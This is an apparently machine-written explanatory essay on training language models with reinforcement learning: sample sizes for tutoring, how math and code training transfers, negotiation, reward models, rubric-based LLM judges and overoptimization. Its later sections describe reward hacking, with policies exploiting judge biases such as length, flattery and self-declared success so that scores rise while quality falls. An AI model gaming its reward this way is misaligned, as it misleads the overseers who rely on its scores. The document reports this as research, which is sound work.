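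AlphaZero could lose millions of games without hurting anyone. An AI tutor learning by trial and error has to try some bad explanations on real students, who may end up more confused or give up on the topic. In medicine, a bad choice can injure someone. Developers therefore restrict what a policy may try, which also limits what it can learn.

These precautions take time. In *The Two Roles of Simulators in RL*, Jiang notes that collecting data in a clinical trial easily takes months, and that even a change to an online recommendation system often needs approval. Jiang's students also often need weeks or months of trial and error to get a standard reinforcement learning algorithm working on a new problem, even in a fast simulator. With patients or pupils, each failed attempt would require another round of approvals and data collection.

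### The number of conversations needed

Suppose one style of reply satisfies 60 percent of students and another satisfies 55 percent. A developer who wants to tell them apart has to choose how much risk of error to accept. A common choice is 95 percent confidence, which means a 5 percent chance of finding a difference where none exists, and 80 percent power, which means an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference of this size. The number of conversations needed for each style is then

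n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.60 × 0.40 + 0.55 × 0.45) / (0.60 − 0.55)² ≈ 1,530

The values 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the chosen confidence and power. The comparison takes about 3,060 conversations in all, each with a different student. At half an hour per session, that is 1,530 hours of students' time to choose between two styles. Because the difference is squared, smaller improvements quickly become very expensive to detect:

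| Satisfaction rates | Conversations per style |
|---|---|
| 60% and 50% | 385 |
| 60% and 55% | 1,530 |
| 60% and 58% | 9,490 |
| 60% and 59% | 37,800 |

Real studies have the same limits. Suh and colleagues had 283 people compare assistants, and their results still had margins of error of about 4 percentage points. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* reports on an experiment with 274 learners. Those who received ChatGPT's hints improved by 17 percent, compared with 1.85 percent for those who had no help. But the experiment couldn't establish whether ChatGPT's hints were better than those of human tutors, and training depends on detecting small differences of that kind.

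If one version of a coding agent passes a task 60 percent of the time and another passes it 55 percent, the developer also needs about 1,530 runs of each to compare them. But every run can start in an identical container, a sealed copy of the software and files. If a run takes five minutes and 1,000 containers work at once, the comparison takes about 20 minutes. Simulated conversations are also cheap. Laban and colleagues ran more than 200,000 for about $5,000, or roughly 2.5 cents each.

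Resets would also reduce the number of students needed. If every student could try both styles from the same starting point, each would serve as their own comparison. About 310 students would then be enough if 7.5 percent were satisfied only by the better style and 2.5 percent only by the other. Developers can make this kind of comparison in coding by giving both versions the same tasks.

Training makes many small updates based on weak evidence and relies on their errors cancelling out. It doesn't need statistical proof for each update, so the calculation is only a rough guide to how many attempts training needs. The number is still very large. DeepSeek-R1-Zero used 5.3 million attempts, and if each were a half-hour tutoring session, they would take more than 2.6 million hours of students' time.

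### Reward, responses and trials

To train the tutor, a developer needs a reward that reflects whether the student learned, realistic responses to whatever the tutor might write, and enough trials to learn from. Lin and Tomlin distinguish scoring a user's fuzzy goals from simulating the interaction, which remains a problem even when scoring is easy. The number of trials is a separate requirement from realism because a source of responses can meet either one without the other.

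Working with a person doesn't always make the reward hard to obtain, and working alone doesn't always make it easy:

| Task | Reward | Responses from a person | Trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics problem with an answer key | Fixed check | None needed | Cheap |
| Essay | No fixed check | None needed while writing | Cheap |
| Restaurant booking for a customer | Check of the booking record | Needed | Each takes up a customer's time |
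| Tutoring | Later test, with many other influences | Needed | Each takes up a student's time and may do harm |

Whether a task involves a person is separate from whether its result can be checked. A program can confirm that a restaurant has reserved a table for four at seven o'clock under the customer's name, but the assistant still has to find out that the customer wants four seats and what to offer if seven is full. An essay has no answer key, but a model can write a thousand versions from the same prompt without needing a person to take part in each attempt.

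The methods for closing the gap address different parts of the problem. A reward model can score an essay or a tutoring session, but it doesn't generate the student's next message. A simulated student can generate any number of messages, though they may be unlike a real student's. Recorded sessions contain real students' replies, but only to what their tutors wrote. A company with a million students using its tutor can run many trials with real students, but it still has to determine which of them learned.

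## How far training on mathematics and code carries over to other tasks

A company may be able to build an AI tutor without training it on tutoring. If training on mathematics and code improves a language model in general, the company can use problems that a program scores and repeats at low cost, and students will still benefit. Researchers use "transfer" to mean a change in performance on tasks outside the training set.

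The AI policy researcher Helen Toner argued in *2 big questions for AI progress in 2025-2026* (2025) that the pace of progress would depend on where else programs could grade answers automatically, and on how far improvement in the graded areas would spill over into others. She already saw some spillover, because models trained on mathematics and code had learned to notice a mistake and start again, and to break a problem into smaller parts, which are useful skills in many fields. But she said researchers had no principled way to predict how well a skill would generalize.

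Companies also publish too little for outsiders to measure how far training carries over to other tasks in their products. OpenAI's Deep Research, which searches the web and writes reports, received some strong reviews, and OpenAI said it had used reinforcement learning on browsing tasks. Toner couldn't tell whether the product needed a huge amount of training on browsing, or only a little because training on mathematics and code had already made the underlying model quick to learn. She guessed that developers would find ways to grade answers automatically in a few more fields, and could then do very well in many others with small, hand-made training sets of perhaps hundreds or thousands of examples each.

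### The bet on checkable tasks

The most optimistic view is that checkable tasks are all a developer needs. Patel, who has doubts about this view, describes it in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* as the AI labs' big research bet. The labs hope that a model trained on millions of tasks in thousands of different environments will learn to plan, recover from errors and keep working for weeks on a vaguely defined job. Those abilities would be just as useful in work with customers or patients.

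Supporters of the bet respond to the complaint that reinforcement learning needs too many attempts by arguing that a company pays for training once and spreads the cost over billions of sessions. After that, they say, the model only has to learn quickly within each session, and models keep getting better at this. A new employee may need six months to become useful, but a model might fit six months of experience into its context window, the text it can take in at one time. Supporters also point out that researchers once thought language processing had many fundamental problems, which developers overcame by using much more computing power.

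Patel mainly doubts that more coding tasks can supply the information a model would need. He argues that much of it comes to light only in real attempts at things such as running an election campaign or building a business. A developer can't replay these attempts, and their results may take months or years to arrive.

Patel also worries that skill at short tasks may not extend to long ones. If it doesn't, he asks, how could practice at office work prepare a model to build a company from scratch? Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had told him that a model trained on short contexts may get worse when it has to handle long ones. Patel admits that he may be reading too much into this. Amodei was explaining how models cope with large amounts of text, so the remark is weak evidence about their ability to plan.

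Patel calls the question open, but he expects RLVR to produce models competent enough to start real work and learn from it. Much depends on what a task with people requires. A tutor has to work out why a student wrote that 1/2 + 1/3 = 2/5, and practice in mathematics may well help with that. The tutor also has to judge how a discouraged twelve-year-old will react to a third hint, which can't be checked against an answer key.

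### Mathematics training and general ability

*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 20 published models that did well in mathematics. Models trained with reinforcement learning carried more of their gains over to other tasks than models trained by imitation, which often lost some of their general abilities.

These models differed in many other ways, so the team ran a controlled comparison. They took Qwen3-14B-Base, a pretrained model from Alibaba, and trained copies of it on the same mathematics problems. One copy imitated correct solutions written by a larger model. Another trained with GRPO and earned a reward for each correct final answer. The table gives the average score on four tests of each kind:

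| Tests | Before training | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Other reasoning (science, code, planning, medicine) | 30.2 | 45.3 | 51.0 |
| Other tasks (such as following instructions) | 45.7 | 21.1 | 53.2 |

(The paper prints 60.0 for reinforcement learning in the second row, but its four scores average 51.0.)

Both methods improved the model's mathematics, but imitation made it worse at much else. On IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, the copy trained by imitation fell from 69.2 to 42.3, while the copy trained by reinforcement learning scored 70.0. Reinforcement learning starts from the model's own answers, so it can work with smaller changes to the model. Huan and colleagues compared both copies with the original model and found that reinforcement learning had changed word probabilities and internal activity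 less than imitation had. In mathematics, it mostly affected connecting words such as "but" and "so".

Skills can also pass between different kinds of puzzle. *Reasoning Gym* is a library of more than 100 programs that generate puzzles and check the answers. Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Gym*, trained copies of a small model with 3 billion parameters, each on one category of puzzle, and tested them on other categories. Some of the results, in percent correct:

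| Trained on | Tested on | Before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms | Algebra | 23.8 → 52.9 |
| Algorithms | Geometry | 0.8 → 23.2 |
| Games | Algebra | 23.8 → 45.6 |
| Logic | Cognition | 11.6 → 24.9 |
| Algebra | Games | 8.4 → 9.2 |
| Logic | Games | 8.4 → 7.6 |
| Algebra | ARC (visual patterns written as text) | 6.5 → 4.2 |

The full table shows 13 gains and three small losses across 16 pairs of categories. The largest gains are impressive, but all of these puzzles have one short problem statement and an answer that a program can check. Training also slightly rewarded the model for using the required answer format, which may account for part of the improvement where its score started near zero.

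The gains also depended on the model. After training on the library's mathematics puzzles, the Qwen model improved from 48.5 to 58.2 percent on MATH, a separate set of competition problems. A similarly sized Llama model from Meta improved only from 45.1 to 46.2 percent.

### Transfer between programming tasks

A much larger model gained from a small set of programming tasks. In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026) trained Kimi K2.7 Code, a Chinese model with a trillion parameters, on a single pass through 1,700 tasks. The tasks came from their employer, the data company Surge AI. The model had to change an existing software project in 1,000 of them and produce something using a command line in the other 700.

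The reward was the fraction of hidden checks that the finished work passed. In the software projects, it dropped to zero if the change broke anything that had worked before. A change that passed 3 of 12 checks and broke nothing scored 0.25, but one that passed all 12 and broke an old feature scored zero. Partial credit lets GRPO-style training learn from a group of attempts even when none fully succeeds.

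The model improved on all six outside benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Type of task | Tasks | Before → after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | Resolving issues in existing software | 731 | 60.1 → 64.8 |
| DeepSWE | Adding new features | 113 | 31.0 → 43.4 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Command-line work | 89 | 67.4 → 82.0 |
| Terminal-Bench 3 | Harder command-line work | 74 | 1.4 → 12.1 |
| Terminal-Bench 4 | Revised version of Terminal-Bench 3 | 66 | 0.0 → 7.6 |
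| SWE-Marathon | Building complete systems over several hours | 20 | 5.0 → 25.0 |

Mehta and colleagues think the model learned to finish its work properly and gained little new knowledge. Before training, its failed attempts on DeepSWE typically passed 86 percent of the tests for the new feature. In one task with 20 requirements, the original model put two functions in the wrong place and passed 121 of 137 tests, while the trained model passed all 137. Another task was to write a decompression program, with no tool supplied for making test files, so the trained model first wrote a compressor to check its work. These examples come from tasks that only the trained model solved, so they don't show how often it works this way on tasks it fails.

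The SWE-Marathon result bears on Patel's worry about length, because nothing in the training set was on that scale. But the 20-point gain comes from solving five tasks instead of one, and the team ran each benchmark only once. The combined result across the benchmarks is much stronger evidence, because it would have less than a 0.1 percent chance of occurring if training had no effect.

All six benchmarks consist of programming tasks. Mehta and colleagues mention that their group had earlier raised a model's SWE-Bench Pro score from 20.5 to 26.3 percent by training it on office tasks that included no software engineering. So careful working habits can transfer between subjects. An AI tutor could use such habits to plan a lesson or check a calculation, but it can't write a program to test whether the student has understood.

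### The same training in two models

Gains in mathematics are a poor guide to what will happen elsewhere. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained two models on the same 48,000 mathematics problems, which came from Huan's study. One was Qwen3-14B-Base, the model Huan's team had used, and the other was Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT. On 8 of 14 tests outside mathematics, one model improved while the other got worse. Some of the 14 results:

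| Test | Qwen, before → after | Gemma, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science (GPQA-Diamond) | 42.4 → 47.3 | 38.1 → 35.9 |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 54.3 → 66.1 | 69.3 → 65.0 |
| Calling software tools (ToolUse) | 30.9 → 22.7 | 43.3 → 52.6 |
| Questions about a passage (CoQA) | 11.8 → 53.6 | 52.3 → 78.6 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 66.2 → 59.6 | 69.3 → 68.1 |
| Spotting false answers (HaluEval) | 35.8 → 29.1 | 61.2 → 60.2 |

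Some of the changes in opposite directions are tiny, and the two models differ in more than their developer. Gemma had already been instruction-tuned, while Qwen had not. Gemma also improved much less in mathematics, so it had less improvement to carry over.

The results for Qwen are harder to explain, because Huan and colleagues used the same model and problems. In their experiment, training slightly improved the scores for following instructions and spotting false answers, but here both scores fell by more than six points. On the planning test, Huan's team recorded a rise from 10.7 to 65.4, while Cheng's team measured 54.3 before any training. Much of Huan's gain therefore probably comes from how the team ran the test, for example whether the untrained model gave its answers in a form the grader accepted. Excluding the planning test lowers the average gain in other reasoning in Huan's study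 from about 21 points to 9.5.

One failure on the tool test is relevant to work with people. When prompted for five facts about axolotls, the original Qwen model made one correct call to a fact-finding tool. The trained model made the same call but then kept writing. It requested the tool's output, invented further exchanges and repeated the call, so the grader marked it wrong. Extra text often helps in a mathematics problem, but it did harm here because the model needed to stop and wait for a reply.

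### Training as a reweighting of strategies

Cheng and colleagues explain these mixed results by dividing the writing of an answer into two steps. Given a prompt x, the model picks a strategy z and then uses it to write an answer y:

π(z, y | x) = π(z | x) × π(y | x, z)

Training makes strategies more likely if they earn rewards on the training problems. These preferences then spread to other problems that the model represents in a similar way. With a single training problem x, the probability of using strategy z on a new problem x′ becomes proportional to

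π₀(z | x′) × [π₁(z | x) / π₀(z | x)]ᶜ

Here π₀ is the policy before training, π₁ is the policy after it, and c measures how much the model's representations of the two problems overlap. If c is 0, training on x has no effect on x′.

Suppose a program has to add up the differences between every pair of numbers in a long list. It can compare all the pairs or sort the list first, which allows a much faster calculation. Before training, the model compares pairs 60 percent of the time and sorts the rest of the time. It then trains on a problem about the order of a list, where sorting would destroy the information it needs. On that problem, training raises the probability of comparing pairs rather than sorting from 50 to 90 percent.

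If the overlap is complete (c = 1), the weights for the long list become 0.6 × 0.9/0.5 = 1.08 for comparing and 0.4 × 0.1/0.5 = 0.08 for sorting. The probability of sorting drops from 40 percent to 0.08/1.16, or about 7 percent, so the model rarely sorts even though it could still write a sorting program. With c = 0.5, the probability drops to about 18 percent.

Cheng and colleagues found a programming problem that a Qwen model stopped solving after it was trained on mathematics and code. The problem asked for the sum of the differences between all pairs in a list of up to 100,000 numbers. A program that compares the pairs one by one may need about 5 billion comparisons. The original model solved the problem in 375 of 1,024 attempts, and one of its correct programs sorted the list. After the training, all 1,024 of its programs ran out of time, although its average success rate on the set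 of programming problems that included this one rose from 19.7 to 31.6 percent.

The researchers also looked directly for changes of strategy. They had Qwen answer each of 240 questions 16 times before mathematics training and 16 times after, and used another language model to sort the answers by method. The average number of different methods per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. However, 12.7 percent of the trained model's answers used a method absent from the original model's 16 answers to the same question.

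Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning adds abilities or only makes existing ones more reliable. Failing to find a method in a small sample of the original model's answers doesn't prove that training created it. If the original model used the method 2 percent of the time, a sample of 16 answers would miss it about 72 percent of the time. Researchers often test for new abilities by giving a model many attempts at each problem. On the 2024 AIME, mathematics training raised Qwen's success rate on a single attempt from 15.7 to 33.5 percent. But with 1,024 attempts per problem, the trained model solved 25 of the 30 problems at least once, while the original model solved 27. On a set of 100 box-moving puzzles, the trained model solved more than the original, 51 compared with 34. In Cheng's account, both results can come from changing how often the model uses strategies it already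 had.

The account can explain both gains and losses, which makes it hard to refute. Nobody can yet list a model's strategies or measure the overlaps beforehand, so we can't use it to predict which tasks will get worse. It gives a reason to expect problems in conversation, though. In ordinary RLVR, a response that asks a question instead of answering receives no reward, so training should make questions rarer.

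### Overconfidence and repeated mistakes in conversation

Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *ICPO*, trained two small Qwen2.5 models on mathematics with GRPO, then tested them on problems revealed over several turns, using the method of Laban and colleagues. After training, the models were more likely to attempt an answer before they had all the necessary facts. The untrained models tended to get better results in conversations where they made their first attempt later.

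Even so, training improved the final answers:

| Model | Untrained | Standard RLVR | ICPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 17.0% | 26.1% | 32.8% |
| 7 billion parameters | 35.4% | 47.2% | 55.4% |

Standard RLVR made the models so much better at mathematics that they improved overall, even though they answered too early. ICPO, the researchers' method, removes one or two facts from some of the training problems and rewards the model for asking, hedging or declining to answer. The paper's headline figure, an average improvement of 75 percent, matches a comparison with the untrained models. Compared with standard RLVR, the improvement is 26 percent for the smaller model and 17 percent for the larger one.

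Training on single answers can also make a model worse at revising its answers. In *A Simple "Try Again" Can Elicit Multi-turn LLM Reasoning*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 3 billion parameters on mathematics, then gave it five chances at each problem, asking it to try again after each wrong answer. When all five attempts failed, the model gave the same wrong answer every time in about 70 percent of cases. They also compared published models before and after reinforcement learning, and the share of distinct answers fell in each of them. It fell from 78.0 to 65.7 percent in one model with 32 billion parameters, and from 38.0 to 15.4 percent in a much smaller one.

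Liu and colleagues attribute the repetition to training concentrating probability on a few answers. If a model gives three answers with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, two independent attempts match with probability 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.38. If training raises the first answer to 0.9 and leaves 0.1 for a second, the probability of a match rises to 0.82. This calculation assumes that the model ignores the feedback, which it could use to rule out answers that have already failed.

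To teach this, the researchers included the request to try again in the training. The model solved 52.3 percent of mathematics problems within five tries before any training, 79.7 percent after ordinary training and 88.5 percent after training with repeated tries. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the figures were 75.2, 66.8 and 85.2 percent. MMLU questions have four options, so a model that never repeated an answer would always be right by the fourth try. The score therefore depends on how readily the model changes its answer as well as on its knowledge, and ordinary mathematics training seems to have made the model less likely to change its answer.

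### Learning from feedback

A model can learn to use feedback in one subject and then do so in another. *Learning to Learn from Language Feedback with Social Meta-Learning* (Cook, Antognini and colleagues, 2026) turned 2,000 competition mathematics problems into conversations between a student and a teacher. The student was Gemma-3-12B-IT, the model in training, and the teacher was a language model that knew the correct answer and offered guidance. A conversation earned a reward if the student solved the problem within four turns.

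After this training, the student also made better use of feedback on programming problems, where the teacher could see the results of test runs. A student trained on programming improved in the same way at mathematics. The benefit lasted through conversations of ten turns. A comparison model trained on single answers, with four times as many attempts per problem, did about as well on the first turn but fell steadily behind as the conversation went on. Extra practice on single answers therefore couldn't replace practice in conversation.

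Cook and colleagues then tested the models on the problems that Laban's team had split into pieces. On complete mathematics problems, the original model scored 92.0 percent, the single-answer model 94.4 and the conversational model 94.1. When a simulated user revealed the problem in pieces, the scores were 62.7, 63.7 and 69.9. Single-answer training therefore barely helped in this setting, although Wang and colleagues had found that it helped a lot. This is probably because Gemma could already solve nearly all of the complete problems, so it had little mathematics left to learn, while the small Qwen models had much more.

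Conversational practice on complete problems made the model only slightly more likely to ask questions. To encourage questions, the researchers first trained the model to imitate conversations with useful questions inserted, then applied reinforcement learning. On the split problems, the resulting model was more than five times as likely as the original to ask for clarification.

Mehta and colleagues cite a result that suggests easier transfer. Their group had trained a model to satisfy long lists of constraints in single responses, and its largest gains came in conversation, including 22.1 points on a test of remembering earlier instructions. Remembering instructions is close to what the training had rewarded, unlike asking for a missing fact, which may be why the latter needed separate training.

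### Negotiation

In negotiation, the other party may want something different from the model and may have reasons to hide it. In *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators*, Hua, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to act for a user in six settings, including dividing items, haggling over second-hand goods, agreeing on job terms and scheduling meetings. With their method, SocialRL, they trained a separate version of the model in each setting and tested every version in all six.

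Training on one negotiation game mainly helped in games with a similar structure. Training on a broad game, in which the parties bargain over several issues, helped in nearly all the others, but training on the most unusual games didn't help elsewhere. If skills transfer this unevenly within negotiation, there is little reason to expect training on mathematics to improve every kind of negotiation.

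The comparison with larger models also suggests that skill at mathematics and programming carries over little to negotiation. A small model that combined the six specialists had an average utility (a measure of how good the outcomes were for the user) of 0.627, compared with 0.625 for GPT-4.1, 0.619 for GPT-5.1 and 0.613 for GPT-5.2. The newer GPT models are much stronger at mathematics and programming than GPT-4.1, yet they negotiated no better. Hua and colleagues observed that leading models often revealed private information without being asked and gave way at the first resistance. They blame training that rewards assistants for being open and agreeable, so a lack of transfer from mathematics may be only part of the explanation. The small model had a similar weakness before training. As a buyer, it opened below its target price in only 3 percent of negotiations, compared with 78 percent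 after training.

None of the seven experiments on mathematics, code and puzzles tested a model with real people. Huan, Stojanovski, Mehta, Cheng and their colleagues used benchmarks. In the conversational experiments, Wang's team used a simulated user to supply the missing facts, Liu's team used fixed phrases, and Cook's team used a language model as the teacher. SocialRL's software allows a person to take part in a negotiation, but its main results compare language models with one another. These experiments can show that a model asks more questions or holds out for a better price, but not whether a real student or seller would respond as the simulation did.

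### Current models on checkable and open-ended work

The strongest models now do very well on long tasks with checkable answers. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, measures how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks that a model completes half of the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), it reported up to 27 hours for the best public models on a new and harder set of tasks. In March 2025 the figure was about an hour. METR also found that models usually match or beat the skilled people it tested on coding and optimization, and are improving on work that is hard to score.

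In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan see a "growing chasm" between performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. This is compatible with METR's findings if models are improving at both kinds of task but faster at verifiable ones. A widening gap counts against the hope that training on verifiable tasks will improve performance on all other tasks equally. Models have still made real progress on open-ended tasks, but transfer can't account for all of it, because developers also train models on such tasks directly, using learned rewards and other language models as judges.

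## Rewards for tasks that have no answer key

To train a model directly on open-ended work, a developer needs another way to score its responses. One option is the reward model used in RLHF, which learns from people's choices between responses. Another is to have a language model grade each response against a list of criteria. If an expert has already written a good answer, the developer can also score the policy's reasoning by how likely it makes that answer.

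### Reward models trained on human choices

People often find it easier to say which of two summaries is better than to give each one a consistent mark out of ten. A reward model turns such choices into scores. It is usually a language model with an extra layer that outputs a single number, r, for each response. Its training assumes that the chance of a person preferring response A to response B depends only on the difference between their scores:

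P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Statisticians call this the Bradley-Terry model. If A scores 1.2 and B scores 0.2, the difference is 1, and the formula gives a 73 percent chance that a person prefers A. Equal scores give 50 percent, and a difference of 3 gives 95 percent. Adding 10 to both scores doesn't change the probability, so a score is meaningful only relative to other scores.

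For each pair, training penalizes the reward model by −log P, where P is the probability the model gave to the response the person chose. In the example, the penalty is 0.31 if the person chose A and 1.31 if the person chose B. Training adjusts the scores to reduce the total penalty over many thousands of pairs.

OpenAI showed how well this could work in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020). The task was to summarize Reddit posts in fewer than 48 tokens. The team trained a reward model on 64,832 comparisons between summaries, then used it to train the policy with PPO. People preferred summaries from the 1.3-billion-parameter policy to human-written ones 61 percent of the time. For a model ten times larger that had learned only by imitation, the figure was 43 percent.

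The reward model also learned that labelers tended to prefer longer summaries, so the policies learned to write up to the length limit. According to OpenAI's post on the project, *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, people preferred a larger policy's summaries to the human-written ones 70 percent of the time, but only 65 percent after an adjustment for length. The reward model favored length more than people did. When an editor had improved a summary by shortening it, people chose the shorter version 76.4 percent of the time, and the reward model chose it 62.6 percent of the time.

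Developers still use the Bradley-Terry formula, though the model that makes the comparison has changed. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), a report on a large open model, describes a language model that compares each response with a fixed reference response. The developers convert the result into a Bradley-Terry win rate and use that as the reward. A response with invented citations or overconfident claims gets a reward of zero, however well it compares with the reference.

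### Rubrics scored by an LLM judge

A preference between two responses doesn't include the reasons for it. A rubric spells the reasons out as a list of criteria, and an LLM judge, a language model instructed to score another model's output, decides which of them a response meets. The reward is the weighted share of criteria met:

r = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … )

Here w is the weight of a criterion, and c is 1 if the response meets it and 0 if it doesn't.

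Suppose a customer writes for the third time about a coffee machine that arrived broken. She has already sent photos, and she needs a working machine by Saturday. In reply A, the assistant apologizes for the broken machine, writes that it understands how frustrating this must be, promises a replacement by next Wednesday and asks for photos of the damage. In reply B, it writes that it has her photos, that she doesn't need to do anything else, and that a new machine will leave tonight and arrive on Friday. A reasonable-looking rubric gives these scores:

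| Criterion | Weight | Reply A | Reply B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apologizes for the specific problem | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Acknowledges the customer's frustration | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Offers a refund or replacement | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Gives a date | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Avoids blaming the customer | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| **Reward** | | **15/15 = 1.00** | **10/15 = 0.67** |

Most customers in her position would probably prefer reply B. The rubric has no item about asking for something the customer has already sent, and any date satisfies the fourth item, even one after Saturday. If these two replies made up a GRPO group, reply A would get an advantage of +1 and reply B −1, so training would make the worse reply more likely.

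Criteria written for each particular message would catch more of this. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) had language models write a separate rubric for each of about 40,000 questions in medicine and science. The rubrics usually had seven or eight items, and the models could see a reference answer while writing them. One rubric, for a question about a patient with dangerously acidic blood, gives the most weight to applying the right formula and recommending a safe first dose.

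The team then trained a 7-billion-parameter model with GRPO, using the small GPT-4o-mini as judge. In the most successful version, the judge read the whole rubric and gave one overall rating instead of adding up the items. Compared with a judge that rated each response from 1 to 10, this version raised scores by up to 31 percent in relative terms on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by doctors. It raised scores by up to 7 percent on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test.

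A smaller experiment on HealthBench helps to separate the effect of the rubric from the effect of the reference answer:

| Training method | Score on 1,000 held-out conversations |
|---|---|
| Imitation of expert answers | 20.4% |
| Rating from 1 to 10 | 23.9% |
| Rating from 1 to 10, judge sees a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric written without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric written with a reference answer | 35.9% |
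| Rubric written by people | 34.8% |

The rubric added about 8 points without a reference answer and about 4 with one, so much of the largest gain came from access to a good answer. HealthBench also favors this kind of training because it scores responses with rubrics, and in the main comparison GPT-4o-mini judged responses in both training and testing. The smaller gain on GPQA-Diamond doesn't have that problem. Gunjal and colleagues tested only medicine and science, and they list dialogue among the areas that still need testing.

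Rubrics can also work alongside fixed checks. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubric methods, describes an experiment that used fixed checks for problems with definite answers and rubrics for open-ended questions. The combination did better than either kind of reward alone.

### How judges go wrong

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats a judge's score as the sum of true quality, bias and random noise. The noise tends to average out over many attempts, but the bias doesn't, and a policy can raise its reward by producing responses that the judge overrates. Known biases include higher scores for long answers, flattery and responses that declare their own success.

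*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) checked the decisions of cheaper judges against a panel of three leading models from different companies. GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 83 percent of medical criteria and 76 percent of science criteria. In science, it wrongly credited 20 percent of all criteria and wrongly rejected 4 percent. GPT-OSS-120B, a stronger and more expensive judge, agreed with the panel 92 percent of the time in both subjects.

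The researchers sorted 53,447 cases in which a training judge gave credit that all three panel members refused. In 36 percent, the response met only part of a criterion, such as giving one of two required facts. In 35 percent, the judge filled in something the response never stated, and in 29 percent it accepted something merely related to what the criterion required. The strong judge made about one-seventh as many of these mistakes as the weak one, but in nearly the same proportions. *MetaRubric* (2026) uses the term "vacuous credit" for high marks on a criterion whose required content is missing.

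Judges are also sensitive to details that have nothing to do with quality. Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, warn that reordering the options or moving the instructions can change results by as much as the improvements researchers report. They recommend using a programmed check wherever one exists.

### The model's own probabilities as a reward

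Judges cost money and make mistakes, so some researchers do without them. Yu, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *RLPR*, use the policy itself to score its reasoning. The policy first writes its reasoning and an answer. The training program then replaces that answer with the reference answer and computes the probability that the policy gives to each token of it. If the reasoning was good, the right answer should now look likely. The reward is

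r = (mean token probability with the reasoning) − (mean token probability without it)

with negative values set to zero. If the reference tokens have an average probability of 0.55 after the reasoning and 0.30 without it, the reward is 0.25. The subtraction prevents the policy from earning a reward for answers it would have found easy to guess anyway.

Yu and colleagues take the mean of the token probabilities, whereas an earlier method, VeriFree, multiplies them, which makes the reward depend heavily on the least likely token. They compare the sequences (0.01, 0.7, 0.9) and (0.05, 0.7, 0.9), which might differ only because of a synonym. The second product is five times the first, while the means are 0.54 and 0.55. When they replaced the mean with the product, accuracy on TheoremQA, a test of applying scientific theorems, fell from 55.4 to 33.5 percent.

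The researchers trained models on 77,000 questions from outside mathematics. The table gives average accuracy on four tests of general reasoning:

| Model | Before training | Rule-based check | RLPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 44.9% | 54.7% | 56.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40.5% | 44.4% | 48.5% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 24.3% | 32.4% | 33.8% |

RLPR has an advantage over rules when a correct answer can take several forms, because a rule may reject a correct answer that is worded unexpectedly. But RLPR needs a reference answer for every question, and most of the answers in these tests are short.

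Multiplying token probabilities makes the reward for a long answer extremely small. If each token of a 100-token answer has a probability of 0.9, the product is only about 0.00003, and at 0.5 per token it is practically zero. In *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*, Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026) tested several probability-based rewards on short mathematics answers, long proofs and general instructions. Rewards based on the product produced no learning on the long answers. Averaging the token probabilities, as in RLPR, avoids the tiny product but also failed in at least one of their settings. Only the logarithm of the probability worked in every setting, and the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) also describes it as more practical for long references. In the tests on long answers, however, the logarithm did no better than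 ordinary imitation, and the model almost stopped writing out its reasoning.

Conversation poses a further difficulty because a good reply to the customer with the broken coffee machine could take thousands of forms, and the reference is only one of them. Reasoning that leads to a different good reply may make the reference less likely, and so receive no reward.

### Overoptimization

All of these rewards are imperfect measures of quality. At first this does little harm, because a policy that gets better usually also scores better. As training continues, the easy improvements run out and the policy increasingly raises its score by exploiting errors in the reward. The score then keeps rising while true quality levels off and falls, which researchers call overoptimization.

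In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues trained summarization policies with weaker and weaker penalties for diverging from the starting model. Eventually the reward model's predictions became negatively correlated with people's preferences. In one post, a 28-year-old man asked whether he was too old to take up gymnastics. A heavily optimized policy's summary of it began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons".

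Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the whole curve. Human judgments at every stage would have cost too much, so a large "gold" reward model stood in for the people. It labeled 100,000 pairs of responses, which the team used to train smaller reward models. They then trained policies against the small models and tracked the gold score. With reinforcement learning, it followed

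R(d) = d(α − β log d)

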